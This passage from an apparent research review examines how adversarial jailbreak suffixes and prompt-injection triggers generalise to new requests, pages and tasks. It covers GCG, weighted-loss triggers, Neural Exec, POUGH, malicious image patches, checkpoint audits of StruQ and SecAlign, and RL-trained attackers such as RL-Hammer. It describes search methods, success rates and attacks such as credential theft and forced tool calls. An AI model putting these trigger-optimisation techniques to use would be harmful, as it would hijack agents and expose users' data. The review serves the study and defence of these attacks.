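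The averages are lower and the gaps are wider. Success also varied among the three suffixes for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 30 points on seen requests and 20 on unseen ones, so one suffix's results are weak evidence of what the method usually produces. On unseen requests, the suffixes still kept about 86% of their success on Vicuna and about 76% of it on Llama 2.

Zou and colleagues also tested 388 new requests on models that the suffixes had not been optimised on. The better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna models succeeded on 34.3% of the requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the requests alone. On Claude 2, no request succeeded with or without the suffix. Changing only the requests had lowered success on Vicuna by just two percentage points, so the change of model probably caused most of the loss. The well-known figure of 86.6% for GPT-3.5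 is a Success@4, meaning that a request counts as a success if any of four texts works.

In a 500-step search, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the training models did not get worse. Zou and colleagues suggest that the later suffixes may have overfitted to the training models. This result doesn't show whether those suffixes also did worse on new requests to the same models.

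### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

Some of the held-out test requests in AdvBench differ from the training requests only in wording. Meade and colleagues note that earlier researchers had complained about the list's lack of variety, and give the example that 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb".

A random split will usually put requests that mention bombs in both the training and test sets. If an experimenter draws 25 training requests from a list of 520, the chance that at least one mentions a bomb is about 72%. Another 100 requests drawn for testing will contain about five more. A suffix that works only on this topic would then succeed on "unseen" requests that ask for much the same thing as the training requests.

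Near-duplicates bring the unseen ASR closer to the seen ASR, so the generalisation gap looks smaller than it would be on truly new requests. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. The bomb requests make up 5% of the list, so by themselves they could account for about five points of the unseen ASR, far less than the 98% and 84% that Zou and colleagues reported. But they are only one cluster, and a keyword count misses requests that express the same idea in different words. The results show that a suffix carries over to other requests of the kind found in AdvBench. Testing whether it carries over to other kinds of request would require a different list. The later discussion of measurement covers remedies for overlap between seen and unseen requests.

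### Thirteen models and four other benchmarks

Meade and colleagues supplied such a test. They replaced the full AdvBench with a more varied subset of 50 requests that Mehrotra and colleagues had selected, optimised suffixes on 25 of these, and kept the other 25 for testing. They added four benchmarks from other sources:

- MaliciousInstruct, with 100 requests covering ten malicious aims such as theft and tax fraud;
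- I-CoNa, with 178 requests for hate speech;
- I-Controversial, with 40 requests about subjects such as vaccination and immigration;
- Q-Harm, with 100 questions from a dataset used to train assistants.

The experiment covered 13 open models from eight families, with three suffixes for each and up to 24 hours of computing per suffix. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, classified the responses in place of the list of refusal phrases. Meade and colleagues reported the gain over the direct-instruction baseline, counting negative gains as zero. That baseline was sometimes high, with Vicuna-7B giving harmful responses to 35% of MaliciousInstruct without a suffix.

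In the four models shown in detail, suffixes optimised on 25 AdvBench requests also worked on the other 25, and almost as well on hate speech, controversial subjects and MaliciousInstruct. None of the training requests dealt with hate speech. This is the best evidence in the early jailbreak literature that near-duplicate requests do not explain the whole result.

The gain on Q-Harm was much lower, probably because Q-Harm contains fewer harmful questions rather than because the triggers generalise poorly. One of the examples that Meade and colleagues print from it asks which country the Dutch live in, and an honest answer to that is harmless whatever suffix is added. They also tested a model with almost no safety training. Without any suffix, it gave harmful responses to 65% to 76% of the requests in each of the other four sets, but to only 36% of those in Q-Harm.

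Strangely, all four models showed a higher gain on the 25 unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 seen ones. Optimising on a request should not make the suffix worse at it, so the likely cause is a difference between the two halves. Meade and colleagues used the same 25 training requests in all their experiments. If the unseen half contained three more requests that are easy to jailbreak, every model would score 12 points higher there. The agreement of the four models is then much weaker evidence than it seems, because all four were tested on the same split. The halves may also have had different baselines, which would leave less room for a gain on one of them.

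Because the gap was negative, the overlap effect must have been smaller than the difference in difficulty between the two sets of 25 requests. In the rerun on the full AdvBench, which used other requests and the older way of counting, the gap was about 12 points in the opposite direction. With samples of this size, the choice of requests can determine whether the gap is positive or negative.

### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

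Developers had taught all four of these models to refuse by *fine-tuning*, which means further training on examples of good answers. Six of the 13 models (the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models) had gone through *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues found these six much harder to attack.

On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three suffixes optimised directly on the model raised the attack success rate (ASR) by only 4 points on average, and two of them had no effect even on the requests they were optimised for. Because the search failed to find suffixes that worked well on the original requests, a low ASR on new requests would not be evidence of overfitting.

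To test whether a model could acquire this resistance by imitation, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, on answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the fine-tuned model was about as safe as the preference-optimised models, giving harmful responses to 0.2% of requests on average across the five benchmarks. But suffixes began to defeat it within the first few steps of the search, so it had learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming robust to triggers. Two other fine-tuned versions of the same base model behaved similarly.

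This comparison is fairly well controlled, since the copies and the original share a base model. However, Llama-2-7B-Chat also had different training data, so preference optimisation itself may not explain the difference. Later research on model internals looks further into why some suffixes transfer more widely than others.

The paper's title refers to transfer between models, which was inconsistent. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B, another fine-tuned model, but optimising on the combinations of models that Zou and colleagues had recommended gave an average gain of zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models. Suffixes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG does not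 reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible.

Suffixes that worked on the model they were optimized on mostly also worked on new requests, so the title should not be read as a claim about tasks.

### Suffixes learned from a single request

If 25 requests are enough to find a suffix that works on many others, perhaps fewer would do. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, used one. Their method changes the loss that GCG minimises. The target response is a phrase such as an agreement to help, a restatement of the request and the start of a numbered list. GCG gives all its tokens equal weight. Wang and Qi give more weight to the tokens that the model is currently least willing to produce. If $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of the target, its weight and the new loss are

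$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\alpha}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i L_i,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how uneven the weights are. For a target of three tokens with losses of 4, 1 and 1, the ordinary average is 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the first token gets 91% of the weight and the new loss is about 3.7, so the search will work almost entirely on that token.

In practice, the heavily weighted tokens mostly concern the form of the answer, such as "sure" or "step". Tokens that repeat the subject of the request get less weight, perhaps because the model can copy them from the prompt. This may explain why one request could be enough, since the search mostly optimizes the part of the target that any request would share. Wang and Qi add a second term that lowers the probability of the word "I", which nearly all refusals contain.

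They then attached each suffix to other AdvBench requests. Four suffixes that they present as examples succeeded on 76% to 96% of these, and each imposed its own format on the answers, such as numbered steps or the layout of a mathematical theorem. These examples show how well a suffix made from a single request can work, but not how well a typical one does. AdvBench contains clusters of near-duplicate requests, so some of the new requests may have resembled the original one, but a suffix made from one request can overlap with at most one cluster.

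What the old and new requests have in common here appears to be the start of a compliant answer.

Wang and Qi also tested the weighted loss on a different goal, making a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. They optimised a suffix on 80% of a collection of 170 such instructions and tested it on the rest, so the instructions were new but the attack goal was the same. The model's output contained 92% of the tokens in the unseen instructions, compared with 85% for a suffix optimised with the ordinary loss.

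With one suffix per request, the new method succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 66.0% in their own run of GCG. Part of the resistance to triggers that Meade and colleagues found in Llama 2 may therefore have been due to a weak search. The models were from 2023, as were most of those in the earlier experiments. None of these three jailbreak papers compares seen and unseen requests on a chat model released after early 2024, so their percentages are not estimates for current assistants.

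### New classification tasks and a newer kind of model

Soor and colleagues returned to classification, this time with language models that can do several tasks. They reran the 2019 method and also developed their own way of optimising a suffix. Their method represents each position in the suffix as a blend of many tokens, which ordinary gradient methods can adjust smoothly, and turns the blends into real tokens at the end. They optimised each suffix on five tasks at once: sentiment, inference, paraphrase detection, yes-or-no questions and physical common sense.

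Soor and colleagues optimised a four-token suffix on training examples from five tasks and tested it on other examples from the same five. The experiment therefore tested transfer to new inputs, although they describe it as transfer to "unseen tasks". On Qwen2-1.5B, with no worked examples in the prompt, the suffix lowered accuracy by 28 points in paraphrase detection and 17 in sentiment, but only 6 each in inference and physical common sense.

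When the suffixes were moved to another model, Phi-1.5, those of four, six and ten tokens all lowered its accuracy in paraphrase detection by exactly 45.3 points, from 73% to about 28%. Guessing at random between the two answers would give about 50%. The identical drops suggest that each suffix made the model give the less common answer to every question, which would also explain why it did worse than guessing. A suffix of this kind works on any input because it makes the input irrelevant, much as the negative words did in SNLI.

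More recently, *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a document and answers a question set by the developer. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer and doesn't write any text. The question defines the task, so the same model can sort news in one application and patents in another. The attacker can add a suffix to the document but cannot change the question.

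Liu and colleagues searched for suffixes using only the probabilities that Jev returns. Their program makes small random changes to a suffix, such as swapping or deleting words, and keeps the versions that most raise the average probability of "no" over ten documents. The suffix is limited to 32 tokens, and it may not name the subject of the question, so the correct answer remains "yes". They ran one search for each of nine text-classification datasets, then tried each suffix on up to 30 new documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently.

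The suffixes changed the answer for 114 of 264 new documents, or 43%. Neither a neutral note in the same place nor the searches' starting text changed any answers. The suffixes' success rate ranged from 10% on news articles and scientific abstracts to 67% on patents. Overall, the shared suffixes did better than separate searches for individual documents, which succeeded on 32% of their targets. This resembles Zou's result on Llama 2, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the shared searches could try 5,000 candidates and the separate ones only 2,000.

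Liu and colleagues then tested each suffix on the other eight datasets, which changed both the documents and the question. The average success rate was 18%, less than half of the 43% on the suffixes' own datasets. Results varied widely. One suffix, found on full-length scientific papers, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, but the rate was below 20% in 51 of the 72 combinations of suffix and dataset. Success also depended heavily on the target dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum messages, suffixes from other datasets succeeded 45% of the time on average, slightly more often than the suffix optimised for it (42%).

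Most of the nine suffixes keep the form of a question about whether the negative answer is accurate, and none is a command. Ordinary injected commands to answer "no" had no effect on Jev. The exact wording also mattered, since no altered version of the suffixes that Liu and colleagues tried changed more than 4% of the answers overall. These suffixes can therefore transfer from one user task to another and still be sensitive to changes in wording. The injection task, turning "yes" into "no", was the same throughout.

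## Experiments on prompt injection at a single model step

A jailbreak suffix normally comes at the end of a message the attacker wrote, so the attacker knows almost all the text before it. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a document or web page without knowing what the user will ask, what else the application will add to the prompt, or where in the prompt the planted text will appear. The trigger therefore has to work in contexts that were not part of the search that found it, and an attacker who wants to reuse it for a different purpose also needs it to work with a new injection task.

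Several experiments, described below, test the first of these without the second. Each covers a single model step, in which the model reads one prompt and the experimenter checks the response. They don't test the series of tool calls that a full agent may need to finish an injection task.

### A fixed goal in new surroundings

Five training samples were enough for Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*. Each sample joined a user's instruction to a text for the model to process, with a trigger of 150 tokens at the end of the text. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat. They set 15 goals for the attacker, of three kinds:

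- A *static* goal is one fixed response, such as a false security warning with a link, whatever the user asked for.
- A *semi-dynamic* goal is a fixed text followed by an answer to the user.
- A *dynamic* goal is a response that takes up the user's request but bends it to the attacker's purpose, for example by asking for private information before going any further.

Their search is GCG with *momentum*. At each step, the program adds the previous gradient to the new one before it shortlists replacement tokens:

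$$G_t = g_t + \delta\, G_{t-1}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient over the training samples at step $t$. With $\delta = 1$, the value they used, every earlier gradient counts as much as the latest, so a token has to score well over many steps to rank highly. Accumulating gradients this way raised the success rate over plain GCG only from 79% to 81% for static goals, but from 21% to 37% for semi-dynamic ones.

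The test set had 200 examples from each of seven language tasks, including grammar correction, spam detection and summarisation. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 81% for static goals, 37% for semi-dynamic and 39% for dynamic. The baseline, a direct instruction without a trigger, never succeeded, and neither did two handcrafted attacks.

Most of this test uses new texts, but Liu and colleagues also kept the summarisation instruction out of the training samples, which makes it a new user task. Static triggers succeeded on 36% of the summarisation examples, compared with an average of 88% on the other six tasks. Semi-dynamic triggers did better on summarisation (68%) than on the other six (32% on average). Keeping an instruction out of training should not make the attack on it easier, so the tasks must differ in difficulty, and which ones are hard depends on the attacker's goal. The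 52-point drop for static goals therefore cannot all be attributed to the missing instruction.

The experiments also included five defences, which provide a second test of the triggers with new text around them. Three only add something around the external text: quotation marks, a warning to ignore instructions inside it, or a reminder of the user's task after it. None of these additions were present during the search for triggers, yet the static triggers consistently got past them. The other two paraphrase the text or split its tokens, which changes the trigger itself. Averaged over all five defences, the attack success rate fell by about a third.

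### How varied the training prompts must be

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs*, asked which training prompts an attacker should choose. Their method, POUGH, looks for a suffix that makes the model give one fixed response to any ordinary user prompt. It starts with 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and picks 50 that differ in meaning. It represents each prompt by the model's internal state after reading it, takes the least similar pair, and keeps adding whichever prompt is least similar on average to those already chosen.

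The search begins with one of the 50 prompts and adds the next when the suffix succeeds on at least 80% of the prompts included so far. This threshold is meant to prevent overfitting. Starting with the prompts closest in meaning to the target response gave an ASR about ten points higher than starting with the most distant ones, but the search took longer.

The test used 1,000 Alpaca prompts and ten harmful target responses, and counted a success only if the output was identical to the target. The average attack success rate was 91% on Llama 2, 85% on Vicuna and 81% on both Mistral and Guanaco. A plain request to ignore the previous text and print one of the targets succeeded 6.3% of the time. A similar request for a harmless sentence succeeded 39.9% of the time, so the harmful content seems to account for much of the difficulty.

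Huang and colleagues ran GCG on a single random prompt and tried the resulting trigger on the test set. Over 50 repetitions, the average ASR was 0.6%. Wang and Qi found that jailbreak suffixes from a search on one request could work on most of AdvBench. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Wang and Qi showed selected examples and needed only a compliant answer, while Huang and colleagues needed one exact sentence.

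Huang and colleagues then varied the training set for a single target, a threat, on Llama 2:

| Training prompts | ASR on the test prompts |
|---|---|
| 50 rewordings of one request for health advice | 5% |
| 50 prompts chosen from the pool to be similar | 82.8% |
| 50 prompts drawn at random, five times | 80.0% to 90.1% (mean 84.3%) |
| 50 prompts chosen to be varied | 92.6% |
| 40 prompts | 78.3% |
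| 30 prompts | 76.1% |
| 20 prompts | 87.0% |
| 10 prompts | 46.4% |

The first row is the clearest case of overfitting in this group of studies. Optimising the suffix on 50 rewordings of one request evidently helped it generalise little more than using a single wording would have. If that search ran to completion, the suffix succeeded on at least 80% of the 50 rewordings, which would make the generalisation gap at least 75 points.

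The evidence for careful selection is weaker. Deliberately similar prompts from the pool did about as well as random ones, presumably because any 50 Alpaca prompts cover a fairly wide range of subjects. The varied set beat all five random draws, but it beat the best of them by only 2.5 points. Going from 20 prompts to 40 lowered the ASR by nearly nine points. More data should not lower it, so the results of single searches probably vary by about this much by chance. An attacker needs to avoid near-duplicates but may not need an elaborate way of choosing prompts.

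The comparison with Liu's method has a similar weakness. Given the same 50 prompts and 1,000 steps, that method averaged 84%, seven points below POUGH. The gap comes from one target, on which Liu's method failed almost completely (4.3% against POUGH's 93.5%). On the other nine targets, Liu's method averaged 93% and POUGH 91%. POUGH's more solid advantage is that it needed only about 13% as much computation.

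### The same web page and other web pages

For an agent that browses the web, most of the prompt is the page. Johnson and colleagues' two experiments with universal triggers show how much a trigger's success depends on whether the page changes. The first experiment used 25 user instructions to search for a trigger and 200 to test it on each of five websites. The lowest attack success rate (ASR) was 83%, on a tour company's site, where the trigger had to make the agent click an advertisement.

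Johnson and colleagues do not state that the 200 instructions exclude the 25 used in the search, but any overlap would matter little. If all 25 were among the 200 and the trigger succeeded on every one, it would still have succeeded on 141 of the other 175, or 81%. A more serious limit is that only the user's instruction changed, while the page, the description of the agent's possible actions and the position of the trigger stayed the same.

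The trigger failed more often when the user's instruction had one obvious action, such as clicking a logo to return to the home page. The model then did what the user wanted. In other failures, the model began by reasoning about the goal, as the agent's prompt suggests, and never produced the target action. The trigger has to override whatever the model would otherwise write, which is harder for some user tasks than others.

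The second experiment, on the theft of login details, changed the page. The trigger made the agent send both the username and the password to the attacker on seven of the eight trained pages (88%) but on only three of the 11 new ones (27%). The agent leaked at least one of the two on six of the new pages. If the two sets of pages had been equally easy, a difference this large in the rate of leaking both would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The new pages may simply have been harder, and eight pages are a small training set, but this is some evidence that a trigger can work with a new sentence from the user and still depend on the page around it.

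### Screens and defended models

Some agents read the screen as an image, so an attacker can hide the trigger in a picture. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes *malicious image patches*, slightly altered regions of a desktop background or a picture on social media. When the agent takes a screenshot, the patch is meant to make the model write a complete harmful program in the format that the agent's software will execute. The search uses the model's gradient, as GCG does, but adjusts pixel values within a small limit instead of swapping tokens.

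The input around such a patch varies in more ways than the input around a text trigger. The model also receives the user's request, its standing instructions, notes on its earlier steps, the rest of the screenshot, and a written list of on-screen elements such as buttons. A separate program makes that list and draws numbered boxes on the screenshot. The attacker therefore needs a patch that leaves the boxes unchanged and still works after the agent resizes the image.

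Aichberger and colleagues report that their patches still work with unseen user requests, unseen screen layouts and other versions of the agent's components, and when the agent encounters a patch partway through an ordinary task. Each patch has its harmful program built in, so the results again show generalisation to new surroundings with the same goal. A large image also gives the search many more values to adjust than a short text does, so the results are a poor guide to what text triggers can do.

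With text, a search may fail only because it was weak. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) examined models that developers had fine-tuned to ignore instructions in external data. Fine-tuning changes the weights gradually, and a developer can save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, along the way. Yang and colleagues attacked an early checkpoint first, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for attacking the next, and so on up to the final model. To find a universal suffix, they also added the training prompts one at a time at each checkpoint. If no suffix worked on all the prompts, they carried the one with the lowest average loss forward to the next checkpoint.

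In earlier tests, ordinary GCG attacks on two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, had success rates near zero. The audit's strongest attacks reached as much as 100% on StruQ and 96% on SecAlign. These figures don't measure success on unseen prompts, but they show that effective suffixes can exist where the usual search finds none. Real attackers don't have the checkpoints, but Yang and colleagues found that universal suffixes optimised on one model also worked on a defended model released separately. They also note that other attacks, including some trained by reinforcement learning, have since broken these defences.

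Much of their testing uses one injected instruction, to print a particular word, with different user tasks around it. They also used a dataset called SEP, in which the injected instructions vary. To score universal suffixes, they report *success@k*, the probability of at least one success when the attacker uses the same suffix on $k$ different samples. If the samples are independent, this is

$$1 - (1 - \text{ASR})^k.$$

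A suffix that works on 10% of samples has a success@10 of 65%, assuming the samples are independent. That assumption is doubtful, since one feature of the surrounding context might cause many failures at once. Success@10 is relevant to an attacker who can plant the same text in many documents and needs only one victim, but it can make a suffix that fails on most new inputs look strong. It differs from the Success@N defined earlier, which counts repeated attempts on a single task pair.

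### New instructions as well

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, set a more ambitious aim, a trigger that makes the model obey any instruction placed inside it. Let $\alpha$ be the injection task, $\Upsilon(\alpha)$ the same text with the trigger around it, and $\Sigma$ the rest of the prompt, including the user task. With $G$ for the model's output, they define a universal trigger by the condition

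$$G\big(\Sigma(\Upsilon(\alpha))\big) \equiv G(\alpha) \quad \text{for every } \Sigma \text{ and } \alpha,$$

where $\equiv$ means that both outputs carry out the instruction, though perhaps in different words. The model should respond as if it had received the injection task alone.

The condition also determines the training target. The program gives the model each injection task by itself and records the answer, then searches for a trigger that makes this answer likely when the task is placed inside another prompt. The target therefore changes with each injection task, whereas POUGH uses a fixed sentence. The search also puts the injected text at random positions inside ordinary passages, so that the trigger does not depend on coming last.

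The injection tasks came from a pool of about 50,000 Alpaca instructions. A generator built the surrounding prompts from interchangeable parts, including standing instructions, user tasks and passages of text or code, with about a million possible combinations. A search used only part of this data, because each step drew a small batch of prompts and instructions and a search usually took 150 to 250 steps. Covering all 50,000 instructions in 250 steps would require drawing 200 per step.

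Pasquini and colleagues tested the triggers on 100 new prompts and injection tasks. The average ASR over four models was 91%, at least twice that of the best of 12 handcrafted triggers. This is close to the "neither" overlap category, since the exact user prompt and the injection task are both new. But the same generator made the training and test prompts, so a new prompt may be a new combination of familiar parts. The Alpaca instructions are also mostly harmless, so the 91% does not cover dangerous requests, which a model might refuse even if it would write a short explanation for an attacker.

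The scoring was fairly generous, and much looser than an exact match. A language model judged whether the output carried out the injected instruction, and a response counted as a success even if the model also did the user's task. This criterion is right for many attacks, because the attacker may not care whether the user also gets an answer.

A second test covered applications that use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which cuts long documents into chunks, compares each chunk with the user's question, and puts only the closest matches into the prompt. An injection can fail if the application splits it between chunks or ranks its chunk too low. Pasquini and colleagues therefore kept their triggers on one line, surrounded them with text about the expected question, and favoured triggers that changed the measured meaning of that text as little as possible.

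With chunks of 500 characters, the complete injection reached the prompt in about 80% of trials. The simulation stopped there, so it did not test whether the model obeyed. If delivery and obedience were independent, the two rates together would imply success in roughly 73% of cases. Pasquini and colleagues also carried out a complete attack on the public chat service HuggingChat, which followed a harmless instruction they had planted on an author's own web page after a web search led it there. They had searched for the trigger on one of the service's chat models, and it also worked on the other four. This is a single demonstration, but the search for the trigger had not included the service's prompt or its way of processing pages.

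Two searches that differed only in their random starting point produced triggers with about 5% of their tokens in common. The triggers still shared some patterns, such as fragments of program code that close one block and open another, and imitations of the tags that mark the start of a user's instruction. Pasquini and colleagues used these patterns to write a trigger by hand, and it outperformed the older handcrafted ones on all five models they tried, including a version of GPT-4. The triggers' effectiveness apparently does not depend on one exact string.

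### Making the model repeat an exact text

Many applications pass the model's output to another program, which will reject a response in the wrong format. In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, Liang, Li and Yu (2024) therefore looked for triggers that give the attacker control over the exact output. The attacker places the full text of the desired output between two fixed pieces of trigger text, and the model is supposed to repeat that output and add nothing. In one of their examples, an application that writes database queries returned a command to erase customers' last names instead of the query the user had asked for.

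The experiments used user tasks from two instruction datasets, with the attack inserted at a random point in the user's message. The target outputs were wrong answers, irrelevant answers in the correct format, or answers taken from other conversations, and half of the examples used JSON. The search for triggers used 5,000 examples, with another 1,600 used to choose the best trigger and 800 left for testing.

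| Model and output format | Exact matches, handcrafted trigger | Exact matches, optimised trigger | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B, plain text | 0.0% | 63.1% | 63.1 points |
| Qwen-2 7B, JSON | 23.4% | 72.6% | 49.2 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B, plain text | 0.8% | 53.4% | 52.6 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B, JSON | 23.1% | 54.8% | 31.7 points |

Across both formats, the optimised triggers produced exact matches in 67.8% of tests on Qwen-2 and 54.1% on Llama-3.1. The handcrafted trigger told the model to ignore other instructions and output the text. It did much better on JSON than on plain text, probably because a model is more likely to copy an answer that is already in the required format. The optimised triggers therefore improved on the handcrafted one by a larger margin on plain text, even where their total success rate was lower than on JSON.

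Position had a small effect, with success about ten points higher near the end of the user's message than at the beginning. The length of the injected text made little consistent difference. Liang and colleagues therefore have fairly direct evidence that their triggers work in varied surroundings. The injection tasks are less novel, because the model always has to copy the text between the two parts of the trigger, and only that text changes. In *Neural Exec*, by contrast, a trigger has to get the model to understand a new instruction and carry it out.

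Transfer to related models was uneven, and a trigger that works across hundreds of new tasks on one model may work poorly on a closely related one. The Qwen-2 trigger gave exact matches in 48.8% of tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, but only 12.9% on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2. On one of the larger Llama models, the optimised trigger did worse with JSON than the handcrafted one (19.4% against 25.3%).

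### Which results can be compared

The success criteria alone can change a result substantially. On Llama-3.1 8B, Liang and colleagues' figure rises from 54.1% to 70.6% if nearly identical outputs count and the model may add text afterwards. The change is greater in their transfer test on the 70-billion-parameter version, where 22.4% of outputs matched the text exactly but 56.7% began with the exact text. The 91% in *Neural Exec* is therefore not enough to conclude that obeying a new instruction is easier to induce than copying a text, especially since the models and the handcrafted attacks used for comparison also differ.

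Liu and Huang both attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Huang also reran Liu's method. Liu averaged 81% with five samples and Huang 84% with 50 prompts, but the three-point difference may not come from the 45 extra examples, because the user tasks, target responses and trigger lengths also differed. The last two studies used thousands of examples, but neither tried a much smaller set, so it is unclear whether new injection tasks require that many. Comparisons within a study are safer, such as Huang's comparison of varied prompts with reworded ones, or Johnson's of the pages used in training with new pages.

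Most of these studies also leave the generalisation gap unknown. Their main results give the ASR on new examples but not on the training examples, and only the login experiment reports both.

| Experiment | Training examples | What was new in the test | What stayed the same | ASR in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 5 samples | Texts; the summarisation instruction | Attacker's goal; trigger after the text | Static goals 81% (36% on summarisation); semi-dynamic 37%; dynamic 39% |
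| Huang and colleagues | 50 prompts from a pool of 1,000 | User prompts | Target response; trigger at the end | 81% to 91%, depending on the model |
| Johnson and colleagues, one website | 25 instructions | User instructions | Page; target action | 83% or more |
| Johnson and colleagues, login pages | 8 pages | Pages | Attacker's goal | 27%, against 88% on trained pages |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Batches from about 50,000 instructions | Prompts and injection tasks | Generator of the prompts; source of the tasks | 91% |
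| Liang and colleagues | 5,000 examples | User tasks and wanted outputs | Source datasets; the operation of copying | 54% and 68% |

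## Attack strategies reused on new tasks by trained attackers and by people

An attacker who writes a new text for each task can succeed on all of them even if no text works on more than one. Much recent research on prompt injection trains attackers of this kind, usually language models that read a task and write an injection for it. People in hacking contests work in a similar way. The success of these attackers on new tasks is not, by itself, evidence of universal triggers.

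Let $t$ be a task pair drawn at random from some population of new ones. A fixed trigger $s$ and an attacker $A$, which writes the text $A(t)$ after seeing $t$, have success rates of

$$P_t\big(s \text{ succeeds on } t\big) \quad \text{and} \quad P_t\big(A(t) \text{ succeeds on } t\big).$$

An attacker can write the same text for every task, so the best possible attacker is at least as good as the best trigger. It can also be much better. If each of 100 tasks is vulnerable to only one text, and that text is different for every task, a perfect attacker scores 100% and no trigger scores more than 1%.

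Many methods fall between reusing a fixed text and letting the attacker write a new one for each task. A template keeps its wording but has slots for task details, such as the slots for the injection task in TAP's universal templates. A set of five triggers may count as successful if any one of them works. A *strategy*, such as posing as someone in authority, lets the attacker choose the wording. The more an attacker can change from task to task, the weaker the evidence a success provides about any one text.

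### RL-Hammer and the pull towards one template

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied it to indirect injection, training an attacker on web-browsing results and testing it on new attack goals in function-call results. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used it to turn an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into an attacker called RL-Hammer.

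For each injection task, the attacker writes eight candidate texts. The training program places each one in a tool's output and checks whether the target model makes the right tool call with the right details. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scores candidate $i$ against the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

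If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The attacker then becomes more likely to write texts like the two that worked. If all eight fail, as usually happens against a resistant model, no candidate stands out and the attacker learns nothing. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on an easy model and a hard one together, with a partial reward for success on only one of them. This joint training raised the attacker's success rate on GPT-4o to 98%, from 0% when it was trained on the easy model alone.

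These figures come from 100 test cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark whose agent has just two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. RL-Hammer had trained on 310 other cases. On the commercial models it had trained against, it succeeded on between 72% (GPT-5) and 98% (GPT-4o) of the test cases, while the plain instruction never exceeded 2%. (The paper's text claims at least 80% on every target, but its table gives 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.)

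Almost every RL-Hammer test case combines a user task and an attacker instruction that both appeared in training, though not together. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reuses the split supplied with RL-Hammer's code, explains that the 510 cases combine 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions and are split at random. Each instruction therefore occurs in 17 cases, and the chance that a given test case's instruction is absent from the training set is less than one in a million. These cases are a much easier test than the "neither" category, and they don't show how RL-Hammer would do with an unfamiliar instruction.

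Wen and colleagues also trained and tested RL-Hammer on AgentDojo, where the agent has all of the application's tools. It succeeded on 51% of the test pairs with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for a handwritten attack. The agents carried out the same instructions only 63% and 40% of the time when they were given as ordinary user requests, so many of RL-Hammer's failures may reflect the agents' limited abilities.

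RL-Hammer could write a different text for every task, but it tended to settle on one pattern. In one run, it put the same polite sentences before and after the attacker's instruction and left the instruction unchanged. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then discard the model and reuse the two pieces of text, which would make them a universal trigger in the strict sense. Runs with other random starting points settled on other styles, including stern orders to drop the original task. Several styles apparently work on the same model, and each run finds one of them.

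This is good evidence that training towards many tasks can lead to a single reusable text, even when nothing requires one. However, the main success rates are for texts that the attacker wrote afresh. Measuring how general the wrapping is would require keeping it fixed and testing it on tasks outside the original 17 and 30.

Counting different texts is also a poor way to count strategies. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for variety, the attacker raised its diversity score by changing letter case or adding an irrelevant question at the start, while keeping the same core injection.

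Using a consistent style across tasks also doesn't guarantee success. *Heads of Security* (2026) prints texts by two RL-Hammer attackers, each trained against a different defended model, for the same two held-out goals. One attacker wrote long, repetitive texts, and both succeeded. The other wrote shorter texts claiming that it already had the necessary permissions, and both failed.

The attacker's success also depended on the target model. After training on GPT-4o and the easy model, the attacker succeeded on 56% of test cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in training, but on only 1% against GPT-5.

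### AutoInject's two kinds of result

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, dealt with the shortage of rewards in another way. Their method, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write a suffix that follows a plain instruction. A second model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. This probability, $r^{\text{pref}}$, becomes part of the reward:

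$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}.$$

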